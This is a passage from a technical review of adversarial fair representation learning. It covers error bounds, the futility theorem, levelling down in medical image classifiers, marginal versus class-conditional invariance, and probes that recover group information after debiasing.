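H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains given the input, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains given only the representation. With the usual logarithmic penalty, these are also the lowest task losses that any task head can reach from X and from Z. In the earlier shortcut example, a real feature agrees with the outcome for 80% of people in the training data and the group agrees for 90%. The lowest possible loss is 0.25 with both inputs, 0.50 with the feature alone and 0.69 with neither, so an encoder that drops the group doubles the lowest loss the model can reach on familiar data. If the removed information adds nothing to the prediction, as with lighting when the task is to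 identify people in Xie and colleagues' photographs, H(Y | X) and H(Y | Z) are equal and removal does not raise the lowest possible loss.

The same reasoning applies to a developer who is willing to give up some accuracy for fairness. In *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) compared training a fair classifier directly on the full input with removing group information first and training on what is left. They scored each classifier on a weighted combination of accuracy and fairness, and called the difference between the two approaches' best scores the "cost of mistrust". This cost cannot be negative, because someone with the original data can also use any rule that works on the cleaned data. Removing group information therefore cannot reduce the lowest error achievable at a given level of fairness.

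McNamara (2019) showed in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Provably Useful Representations, with Applications to Fairness*, that removing group information loses no accuracy when the encoder merges only people who would have received the same decision anyway. He and his colleagues see removal as the solution to a different problem, in which the people who will use the data cannot be trusted with group information. In *Provably Fair Representations*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) give the example of a credit bureau that cleans its data before a bank uses them to decide on loans.

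### The error-sum bound

These inequalities give the direction of the effect but not its size. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) derived a minimum error when the representation is completely independent of the group. Any task head using such a representation makes positive predictions at the same rate in both groups, which is called demographic parity. Here q is this shared rate, and p₀ and p₁ are the true rates of positive outcomes in the two groups.

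1. In each group, some people are false positives and some are false negatives. The group's error rate is the sum of these two shares.
2. The difference between the two shares equals q minus the group's true rate, because each false positive adds one to the count of positive predictions and each false negative takes one away.
3. The sum of two shares is at least as large as their difference, so the error rate is at least |q − p₀| in one group and |q − p₁| in the other.
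4. The distance from p₀ to q plus the distance from q to p₁ is at least the distance from p₀ to p₁.

Together these steps give

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another have a disease. The lowest possible error rates then depend on the shared rate of positive predictions as follows.

| Shared rate of positive predictions | Lowest error, group with 10% disease | Lowest error, group with 30% disease | Sum |
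|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 25% | 30 points |
| 10% | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 points |
| 30% | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
| 40% | 30% | 10% | 40 points |

The two groups' error rates always add up to at least 20 percentage points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. Without the constraint, a perfect model would make no errors in either group.

The whole loss of accuracy may fall on one group. Training minimises the average error over everyone, which favours the shared rate that suits the larger group. If the group with 30% disease makes up a tenth of the population, the shared rate with the lowest average error is 10%. The overall error can then be as low as 2%, but all of the errors are in the smaller group, where the model misses at least 20 of every 30 people who have the disease.

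Adversarial training rarely makes the representation fully independent of the group, so Zhao and Gordon proved a second version, in which the minimum is |p₀ − p₁| minus the distance between the two groups' representations. This distance is the highest score any fairness head could achieve on the 0-to-1 scale that Madras and colleagues used. If the disease rates are 10% and 30% and the best possible score is 0.05, the two error rates must add up to at least 15%.

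Zhao and Gordon also trained networks with and without an adversary on the Adult census data. In their version of the data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, so the bound under demographic parity is 19.7 points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's errors | Difference in rates of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
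| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The ordinary network's errors already added up to more than 19.7 points, so the bound did not require them to rise, but they did. A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in positive predictions and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points to the error and reduced the difference by only 0.4 points. The difference in base rates cannot explain most of the second increase, because the minimum error barely changed between the two settings. The strongest adversary probably destroyed useful information that had little to do with sex, or made training less stable.

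Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversary lowered accuracy on the Adult data by 1.5 percentage points. They were aiming for equalised odds. The error-sum bound does not apply to that target, because a perfect model satisfies equalised odds whatever the groups' true rates are.

Zhao and Gordon also proved a result in favour of removal. If the best decision rule is similar in both groups and the outcome is nearly predictable, making the groups' representations similar limits the difference between their error rates. In the Adult experiment this difference hardly changed, from 11.5 points without an adversary to 10.6 at the adversary's two middle weights and 11.2 at its highest.

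### The futility theorem

The error-sum bound applies only when the groups have different base rates. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, present a more general result, although it gives no minimum loss of accuracy. They divide the input into task features, which the condition causes, and group features, which group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion supplies the task features and the colour of the surrounding skin is a group feature.

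They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the recorded outcome once the task features are known. A dataset can be biased because the condition is more common in one group (prevalence disparity), because it looks different in one group (presentation disparity), or because annotators label the groups by different standards (annotation disparity).

According to the theorem, removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless when the training and test data have the same distribution. Removal is effective if it takes out group information that ordinary training would have left in the representation. It is harmless if the representation still contains as much information about the outcome as the full input does on the test data.

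1. Assume that ordinary training encodes the features it needs to predict the outcome in the training data, and no others.
2. If removal is effective, the ordinary representation must have contained group information. By the assumption, the group features must then have helped to predict the outcome, so the training data are biased.
3. A representation that is independent of the group can depend only on the task features.
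4. If removal is harmless, the task features alone must predict the test outcomes as well as the full input does, so the test data are unbiased.
5. If the two datasets have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once. One of the two properties must therefore fail.

Removing group information loses something useful when the data are biased, and there is nothing to remove when they are unbiased, so Jones and colleagues conclude that the method is futile when the aim is accuracy on familiar data. Jones and Glocker (2025) repeat the argument in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* and add that anyone using the method implicitly assumes that the training data contain a bias that will be absent where the model is used.

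The third step is not true in general, because a representation can use group features to cancel out the group. Suppose condition and group are two independent coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. The task feature is their sum, so the same condition gives a different value in each group, and the group feature is the group itself. Subtracting the group from the sum gives the condition. This result depends on the group feature, but it is independent of the group and predicts the outcome perfectly. If an ordinary network passed both numbers to its task head, replacing them with their difference would remove the group information without reducing accuracy. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversary learned a rule of this kind on their invented data.

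The first step is also open to doubt. Ordinary networks can encode information they do not need, as in Glocker and colleagues' example of coloured shapes. If a disease classifier encodes race without needing it, removing race might not reduce its accuracy. Kim and colleagues' experiment with X-ray models gives some support to this, since removing linear traces of sex hardly changed disease AUROC.

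Neither objection supports the claim that removal improves accuracy. In the coin-flip example, a task head that receives both numbers can do the subtraction itself and is just as accurate. The objections show that removal may sometimes not reduce accuracy on familiar data, but the inequality at the start of this section still rules out a gain for ideal models.

### The reply from regularisation

The arguments above concern only the lowest loss that any task head could reach from a representation. A trained model has a higher loss because its data are limited. By the earlier argument about overfitting, a fairness head can still improve predictions if it narrows the gap between the two by more than it raises the lowest loss.

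In the shortcut example, removing group information raises the lowest possible loss by 0.25, so the model benefits only if the shortfall falls by more than 0.25, which is a large reduction. But if the removed information is useless for the task, the lowest possible loss does not change, and any reduction in the shortfall is a gain.

Jones and colleagues accept in their appendix that a model trained on too little data, or not for long enough, may rely on group features that have no predictive value, and that removal could then act as a regulariser. They doubt that this matters much for large networks trained to convergence on large datasets.

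Many medical datasets are small, however. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) collects ten public medical imaging datasets, five of which contain fewer than 600 images or scans. Vuagniaux and colleagues achieved their gain in face classification with a training set of about that size, 500 images. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fairness head helps in a typical small medical study, and only experiments can settle it.

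### Tests on medical images

Jones and colleagues ran such experiments on five of these datasets. Some datasets record more than one attribute, such as age and sex, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and attribute. For each pair, they used the original training data and three versions with a planted bias. They trained three kinds of model on each of these four versions, with five random seeds each, for 660 runs in total. The first kind used ordinary training, and the second used the adversary from *Learning Not to Learn*, which had worked well on coloured digits. The third used a class-conditional adversary, which compares groups only among people with the same outcome.

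A quarter of the models were trained on the original data, and these test accuracy on familiar data (the planted biases were for shifted tests). In all eleven pairs, the adversary lowered accuracy or barely changed it for both groups. The class-conditional adversary produced the same pattern. Losses were largest where the group was hardest to predict from the image, which Jones and colleagues call low subgroup separability. The next table combines Jones and Glocker's separability measurements with the dataset sizes that Zong and colleagues report.

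| Dataset | Images | AUROC for predicting the group from the image |
|---|---|---|
| PAPILA (retinal photographs) | 420 | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 9,948 | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | 16,012 | Skin type 0.89 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 222,793 | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 370,955 | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

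Jones and colleagues suggest that when an image contains only faint signs of the group, those signs are entangled with signs of the disease, and an adversary damages both. But the datasets with low separability in the table are also the small ones, so the losses may instead come from training an adversary on too few images. Jones and colleagues also used one set of training parameters for all eleven pairs, and a removal strength that suits 370,000 X-rays may be too high for 420 retinal photographs.

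Whichever explanation is right, the pattern counts against the regularisation argument, which predicts the largest gains on the smallest datasets. It does not follow straightforwardly from the theorem either. Jones and colleagues treated the original datasets as unbiased, and on unbiased data an ideal encoder could hide the group without losing accuracy. The losses must therefore come from imperfect training or from bias already in the data, and Jones and colleagues think most real datasets contain some bias.

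Zong and colleagues had earlier run a broader comparison, with more than 7,000 models. They tested ordinary training against ten other methods, including three adversarial ones, which were Madras and colleagues' method, *Learning Not to Learn* and a class-conditional adversary. They ranked the methods for each dataset and attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on overall AUROC, AUROC in the worst-served group or the gap between groups.

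This is weaker evidence than a measured loss, because a method's average rank can hide gains on some datasets and losses on others. The results still make a general benefit from adversarial training unlikely, at least for the small networks that Zong and colleagues used. Yang and colleagues, whose work is more favourable to removal, also found no gain in accuracy on familiar data, though they found little loss.

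Changing how the final model is chosen, a much simpler step, did help the worst-served group. Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues instead considered only versions that no other version could beat for one group without doing worse for another, then chose the one with the highest AUROC in the worst-served group. With ordinary training and no fairness method, this significantly raised the worst-served group's AUROC without significantly lowering overall AUROC.

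### Levelling down

A fairness gap can close because the worse-served group does better or because the better-served group does worse. Philosophers call the second case levelling down. Suppose a model detects a disease in 90% of the men who have it and 80% of the women. If a new model detects it in 80% of both, the gap is gone but women are no better off. If it detects only 75% of cases in both, the gap is also gone, but both groups are worse off.

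A fairness head does not prevent either outcome, because its reversed gradient trains the encoder to make the groups hard to tell apart by any means. The encoder can always discard detail about the better-served group, but the model may lack the information needed to improve predictions for the other group.

In Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's results on the Adult data, for example, the adversary nearly closed the gap in false negative rates between men and women, but the rate rose by 6.8 points for men and fell by only 0.3 for women.

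In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found levelling down in every group. They trained models on the two large chest X-ray datasets with three methods aimed at equalised odds. One used an adversary that tried to identify the group from the model's score, given the true outcome. The other two instead directly penalised differences between the groups' scores. The researchers then increased the weight on the fairness term and recorded the results for each group.

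At high weights, all three methods closed the gaps, but AUROC fell substantially and the predicted probabilities became less reliable. No increase in the weight improved AUROC for any group, and whenever a model detected more true cases, it also produced more false alarms. The two penalties without an adversary had the same effect, so unstable adversarial training cannot be the only cause. The baseline was ordinary training on data with equal numbers from each group, and none of the methods tested beat it for the worst-served group.

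This study's labels call for some caution because a program extracted them from radiologists' written reports. When other researchers checked the program's "no finding" labels on MIMIC-CXR, its F1 score was only 54.3%. If such mistakes are more common in one group, the test data contain the same bias, and a model that corrected for it would look less accurate than it was, as in Blum and Stangl's example of biased records.

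Other researchers have seen the same effect outside chest X-rays. According to Zong and colleagues, a 2022 study by Zietlow and colleagues found that large image classifiers usually equalise performance between groups by doing worse on the better-served group, and that in practice they often do worse on both.

Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, studied hospital records instead of images. They covered 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, and the largest database had more than eight million patients. Jones and colleagues count this among the tests of fair representations, but Pfohl and colleagues penalised differences between the groups' predictions instead of using a fairness head, so the study is only indirect evidence about removing group information from a representation.

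Penalties aimed at equalised odds or equality of opportunity lowered performance in every group, with few exceptions. Penalties aimed at demographic parity had more varied effects. Some changed little, and a few improved predictions for one or more groups. For 30-day hospital readmission, one such penalty raised AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Black patients were the smallest racial group in that database, with 7,813 of 198,644 patients, and the model had performed worst for them. The regularisation argument would predict a gain in a small group, though with so many combinations a few improvements could also occur by chance.

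How much levelling down matters depends on the decision. Zong and colleagues contrast diagnosis with the allocation of intensive care beds. When beds are scarce, giving one patient a bed denies it to another, so a gap between groups itself harms the disadvantaged group. Diagnosing one patient correctly takes nothing from anyone else, so for diagnosis Zong and colleagues suggest judging a model by how well it serves its worst-served group, a standard it cannot meet by getting worse for everyone.

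## The case for removing only what the outcome does not explain

Both cases so far mostly assume that the goal is marginal invariance, where the representation has the same distribution in every group. This is the target of a fairness head trained on everyone. Some researchers argue that this goal is wrong. If group and outcome are correlated, a feature that predicts the outcome usually also predicts the group, so hiding the group completely discards legitimate evidence.

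In the training data of the earlier shortcut example, the outcome is positive for 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. The real feature is present in 80% of people with a positive outcome and 20% of the rest, so it is present in 74% of group 1 and 26% of group 0. An encoder that sees only this feature can satisfy marginal invariance only by discarding it, which would leave the task head with no information about the outcome.

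An encoder that sees the group can do slightly better, but only by treating similar people differently. The most accurate rule with equal rates of positive predictions for both groups is right for 57% of people. One version predicts a positive outcome for everyone in group 0 who has the feature, but for only about a third of those in group 1 who have it, chosen at random. Real networks can behave similarly. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that networks trained for demographic parity often achieved it by using information about race or gender. The more strongly the researchers enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover the group from the network's internal state. They argue that using group information this way is disparate treatment and probably illegal in many settings in the US.

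The conflict disappears among people with the same outcome, because the feature is equally common in both groups. A method that compares groups only within each outcome class would therefore keep the feature and still remove the group label.

### Class-conditional invariance and equalised odds

Class-conditional invariance requires, for every outcome y and group a,

P(Z | Y = y, A = a) = P(Z | Y = y)

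If Z carries no group information beyond what the outcome explains, the predictions satisfy equalised odds. The task head reads only Z, so if ill men and ill women have the same distribution of Z, any task head detects the same share of each. The same applies to healthy men and women, so the false positive rates are equal too.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proved that the error-sum bound falls to zero under this condition, because the groups' rates of positive predictions no longer have to match. With equal error rates in both groups,

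difference in positive predictions = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The absolute values matter here. In the example, the difference is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.48, the gap between 74% and 26%.

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) gives a related argument about shortcuts that exist only in the training data. A perfect classifier's output matches the label. If the label is correlated with an irrelevant variable, such as fur colour in photographs of cats and dogs, the output is too, even if the classifier ignores fur colour. Penalising that correlation therefore penalises the perfect classifier. A conditional penalty, which measures the correlation among animals with the same label, does not, because the perfect classifier gives all of those animals the same output. The written proof covers linear relationships and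 a single numerical label.

Reimers and colleagues say that their assumptions do not fit many fairness problems. In their example, a model predicts absence from work. Pregnancy affects absence, so sex and absence are related where the model is used as well as in the training data. Equalised odds may still be a sensible goal there, but the theorem does not imply higher accuracy.

### Giving the fairness head the outcome

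The simplest way to build a conditional head is to give it the true outcome as an extra input during training, as described earlier. Another way is to train a separate head for each outcome class, for example one on ill men and women and another on healthy men and women. Both designs need the outcome only during training.

*Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022) compared both designs with a new one, which passes the representation through a shared layer and a layer specific to the person's outcome class, then gives the sum of their outputs to a single head. The tasks were classifying the sentiment of tweets, with race inferred from dialect, and identifying a person's profession from a biography, with groups defined by gender and economic status. The fairness score is 100 minus the gap in true positive rates, and the ± figures are standard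 deviations over five runs. For each method, the researchers chose the fairest version whose accuracy on validation data fell by at most 5%.

| Fairness head | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: fairness | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| Standard | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| Standard, with more parameters | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 92.0 ± 3.1 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 62.1 ± 1.3 |
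| Outcome as extra input | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 93.7 ± 3.9 | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 |
| One head per outcome | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 95.3 ± 3.3 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 65.5 ± 4.6 |
| Shared and class-specific layers | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |

Adding the outcome as an input made little difference. The other two conditional designs were two to four points fairer than the standard head, but results varied by about that much between runs. No conditional head improved accuracy over ordinary training.

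Zhao, Coston and colleagues also used one head per outcome. On the Adult census data, this reduced the equalised-odds gap more than Madras and colleagues' single head did. A second version also weighted the task loss so that high and low earners counted equally as groups. This almost eliminated the difference in overall error between men and women, which was about 12 points with the other methods, but it greatly increased total errors. Only a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes, so equal weighting moves the model away from the most accurate rule. On the COMPAS data, where the two outcomes are nearly balanced, every method lost accuracy as the removal strength rose, and this version lost the least.

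### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

Reimers and colleagues did find gains in accuracy on test sets where the shortcut no longer worked. They replaced the head with three statistical measures of dependence and compared the conditional and unconditional versions of each. In tiny training images, every cross was green and every square was violet, while in the test images shape and colour were unrelated. When shape was the label, ordinary training reached 81.9% accuracy, the unconditional measures 58.3% to 75.7%, and the conditional ones 84.0% to 85.4%.

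This is a strange test of the conditional idea because, if all crosses are green, there are no violet crosses to compare them with. The improvement must come from small variations in the measured colour or from a side effect of the penalty. An earlier method that gave its adversary the label scored 74.7%, below ordinary training. Reimers and colleagues tuned their own methods but used published settings for the earlier ones, so comparing the two versions of each measure is more informative than comparing the new methods with the earlier ones.

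The photographs of cats and dogs are a better test. The researchers made eleven training sets, raising the share of dark-furred dogs from 0% to 100% across the sets and lowering the share of dark-furred cats correspondingly. They tested every network on a balanced set.

| Dark-furred share of training dogs | Ordinary training | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
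| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one in every biased training set, by up to four points. It beat ordinary training by at most 1.8 points, and did one point worse at 60% dark-furred dogs. It barely helped at either extreme, where fur colour and species are indistinguishable in the training data, because a conditional method needs some examples that go against the usual pattern.

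### When the conditional target is the wrong one

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the right target depends on what causes what. When the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes the signs on an X-ray, a model that ignores an irrelevant attribute satisfies the conditional criterion.

Causation runs in the other direction when a model predicts from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, because the text causes the votes. Suppose the model should ignore whether a review is positive, but book reviews tend to be both more positive and more often voted helpful. Among the helpful reviews, the negative ones are less likely to be about books, so they were probably voted helpful because they were better written. Writing quality then differs between positive and negative reviews within the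 helpful class, even if it does not differ overall. A conditional penalty would therefore push the model to discard writing quality, while a marginal penalty would not.

The conditional target can also be right if group and outcome are correlated because of how researchers selected the data, rather than because of a shared cause such as the type of product. A developer therefore has to know why the two are correlated, and may not be able to tell from the training data alone.

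Veitch and colleagues tested both targets on Amazon reviews by penalising differences between the distributions of a language model's predictions. They trained the model with one level of correlation between sentiment and outcome and tested it at others. The penalty that matched the causal structure gave the best accuracy on the shifted tests but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set. In a task where the product category shaped the text, the marginal penalty was the wrong one and did harm by making predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

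### Marginal and conditional alignment compared

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison on fairness data in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. Their propositions link marginal invariance to demographic parity and class-conditional invariance to equalised odds, and they note that the individual results were already known. Their experiments test what happens when a method comes close to each target.

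The headline results come from fair normalising flows, not a fairness head. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) introduced this method, which uses a separate reversible encoder for each group and trains the encoders to map the groups to the same distribution. Because the encoders are reversible, a developer can calculate how likely each representation is in each group, and so derive an upper limit on the accuracy of any probe. The limit is only as good as the developer's estimate of the input distributions. The original design also requires each person's group as an input when the model is in use, whereas a model trained with a fairness head does not.

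For the tabular data, Parikh and colleagues created four versions of each dataset. One had the natural prevalence of the outcome in each group, and one had equal prevalence. In the other two, they removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower prevalence. They used three random seeds and 30 configurations for each version, for a total of 1,800 runs. They did another 60 runs on X-rays, to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

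The next table shows results with half of the lower-prevalence group's positives removed from both the training and test data, so the two sets have the same distribution. The equalised-odds gap is the larger of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

| Task and group | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, marginal | AUROC, conditional | Gap, ordinary | Gap, marginal | Gap, conditional |
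|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income (sex) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census: high-level occupation (sex) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime: high violent crime (racial composition) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit: default (sex) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS: reoffending (race) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
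| X-ray: edema (sex) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| X-ray: cardiomegaly (sex) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

On the tabular data, marginal alignment lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 and usually widened the equalised-odds gap. The Dutch training set shows why, since 20% of women and 62% of men in it have a high-level occupation. Predicting such an occupation at the same rate for both groups forces false positives among women, missed cases among men, or both. Marginal alignment did achieve its target, reducing the difference in positive prediction rates between the groups from 0.30 to 0.01.

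Conditional alignment kept AUROC within 0.03 of ordinary training but never raised it. It narrowed the gap in six of the seven tasks. In the seventh, Communities and Crime, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.28, though the result varied widely between seeds. Its test set has only 400 communities, with fewer than 80 in one of the classes the comparison depends on.

The probe results confirm that the two targets remove different information. Parikh and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on each representation and reported the most successful one. On the Dutch data, marginal alignment reduced the probe's AUROC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52, close to guessing. But among people with the same outcome, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.79. To make the groups look alike overall, the encoder had to keep them different within each class. Conditional alignment reduced the within-class AUROC to 0.56 but the overall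 AUROC only to 0.68, as expected when sex and occupation are related.

### Reasons for caution about these results

The appendix's results for individual seeds do not match the reported averages for conditional alignment. On Adult, the three seeds have equalised odds gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, but the reported average is 0.08. On the Dutch data, the reported average is 0.03, but the seeds have gaps of 0.06 to 0.07, slightly worse than ordinary training. The figures for ordinary training and marginal alignment do match. If the individual figures are correct, conditional alignment still preserves much more AUROC than marginal alignment, but it loses most of its equalised odds advantage over ordinary training.

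The gaps also depend on the threshold that turns a score into a decision. The table uses a threshold chosen on validation data to balance the two kinds of error. At a threshold of 0.5, the marginal gap on Adult is 0.06 instead of 0.40, because the model then predicts few high incomes for anyone. On the Dutch data, marginal alignment does badly at both thresholds.

Marginal alignment did better on the X-ray data, where it lowered AUROC by only 0.01 and halved the equalised-odds gap. Smaller differences in prevalence cannot fully explain this, because AUROC fell by 0.07 on Taiwan credit, which has a similar difference. Incomplete removal may explain more of it, since probes could still predict sex from the X-ray representations with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64.

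On X-rays, the strength of alignment mattered about as much as the choice of target. At about half strength, marginal alignment had gaps of 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, as small as those of conditional alignment at full strength, and its AUROC was the same or slightly higher. Parikh and colleagues still conclude that there is no reason to prefer marginal alignment.

Parikh and colleagues also tried standard and conditional adversarial heads on the X-rays, with eight removal strengths and five seeds. Neither head removed the information about sex. In the reported results for the two tasks, probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. The equalised-odds gaps were about 0.03 to 0.04 with the standard head and 0.07 to 0.08 with the conditional one, whereas the theory predicts a smaller gap with the conditional head when removal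 succeeds. They suggest that gains in earlier studies may also have come from incomplete removal. Their main results are therefore evidence about the two targets, but they do not show how well a fairness head can reach them.

### When prevalence changes

Another advantage of conditional invariance is that it can still hold when the outcome becomes more or less common in one group. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women have a disease, and the representation records perfectly who is ill. It satisfies both kinds of invariance. If the disease then spreads to 50% of women, the representation marks 50% of women and 30% of men as ill, so marginal invariance fails. Conditional invariance still holds because the representation is the same for ill women as for ill men, and the same for healthy women as for healthy men.

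In general, each group's distribution is a mixture of its positive and negative cases:

P(Z | A = a) = π_a · P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − π_a) · P(Z | Y = 0, A = a)

π_a is the prevalence in group a. A change in prevalence alters the weights but not the two distributions being mixed, so it can affect marginal invariance but not conditional invariance, which depends only on those distributions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses which standard fairness criteria survive this kind of change and proposes estimating prevalence in the new population before choosing decision thresholds.

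Parikh and colleagues tested this by training models on data with equal prevalence and evaluating them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence. With marginal alignment, the difference in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With conditional alignment, the equalised-odds gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03, but the difference in positive predictions grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

The guarantee holds only if ill people in each group look the same in the new population as they did in training. A hospital with different scanners or sicker patients may not meet that condition. The experiment changed only how many positive cases each group had, and the X-ray experiments did not test a new population.

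### Calibration and hidden differences in severity

Because conditional invariance implies equalised odds, it also conflicts with calibration. In the shortcut example, a representation that contains only the real feature satisfies conditional invariance. But among people with the feature, 97% of group 1 and 31% of group 0 have a positive outcome. The task head must give them all the same score, so the score is too low for group 1 and too high for group 0. If the link between group and outcome disappears where the model is used, 80% of people with the feature have a positive outcome in both groups, and the problem goes away. But if the difference in prevalence is real and lasting, as it is for many diseases, the scores remain misleading.

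Parikh and colleagues compared the average predicted risk with the actual rate in each group. For edema, the difference between the groups' errors was 0.01 after ordinary training, 0.07 with conditional alignment and 0.10 with marginal alignment. On Adult, the differences were 0.02, 0.15 and 0.23 respectively. Conditional alignment was therefore less harmful than marginal alignment, but ordinary training was best.

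Decisions can have equal error rates even if the scores behind them are calibrated. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, study how to construct calibrated scores that lead a rational decision-maker to equal error rates. They add that equalising error rates still generally means departing from the most accurate decisions. Conditional invariance is a stronger requirement because it equalises the whole distribution of scores within each class, not just the error rates at one threshold.

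For a single task, a developer may not need to change the representation. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues aligned only the final score within each outcome class. This gave an AUROC of 0.88 and an equalised-odds gap of 0.02, about the same as aligning the whole representation. Matching only the average score within each class left a larger gap, between 0.05 and 0.08.

Conditional invariance can also hide medically important differences between people with the same label. Suppose that 80% of the men with a disease have a severe form, compared with 20% of the women. A representation that records severity then has different distributions for ill men and ill women, so a conditional head pushes the encoder to remove severity, just as a marginal head removes the real feature in the shortcut example. If the encoder instead keeps some information about severity but makes the two distributions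 match, the same representation may correspond to severe disease in a man and mild disease in a woman. Parikh and colleagues raise this as a conceptual problem but do not measure it. A developer who has severity labels could compare groups within each level of severity, but many medical datasets record only whether the disease is present.

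## Whether the fairness head removes the group information

Most of the arguments so far depend on the representation containing no group information. In practice, a fairness head may leave much of it in place. In the X-ray experiments of Parikh and colleagues, for example, probes still predicted sex with an AUROC of about 0.95 after adversarial training. If much of the information remains, any change in accuracy must come from its partial removal or from a side effect of training.

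### A fairness head at chance and a probe above it

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict either whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis or whether it had mentioned another user, after deleting the emojis and user names. For race, they used a corpus in which an earlier algorithm had inferred each author's race from location and wording. For gender and age, they used tweets by 436 people whose details annotators had looked up. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets, balanced so that the group was unrelated to the outcome and a guess about the group would be right half the time.

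The encoder was a small recurrent network that processed each tweet word by word, and the fairness head had one hidden layer. Under gradient reversal, the head's accuracy fell to around 50% and stayed there, which suggested that the group information had been removed. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a probe with the same architecture as the head, on the same tweets.

| Task and group | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, with head | Probe accuracy, ordinary | Probe accuracy, with head |
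|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (race) | 67.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention (race) | 81.2% | 81.5% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention (gender) | 77.5% | 75.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention (age) | 74.7% | 72.5% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The head removed some group information, cutting the probe's advantage over guessing by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender.

The probe had the same design as the head, so greater capacity cannot explain the probe's success. The group could be recovered even from the tweets the encoder was trained on, so the failure was not limited to new tweets. When Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, the probes were 58.1% to 64.3% accurate. On 166,000 tweets that neither the encoder nor the head had seen, a probe for race in the sentiment task reached 59.7%.

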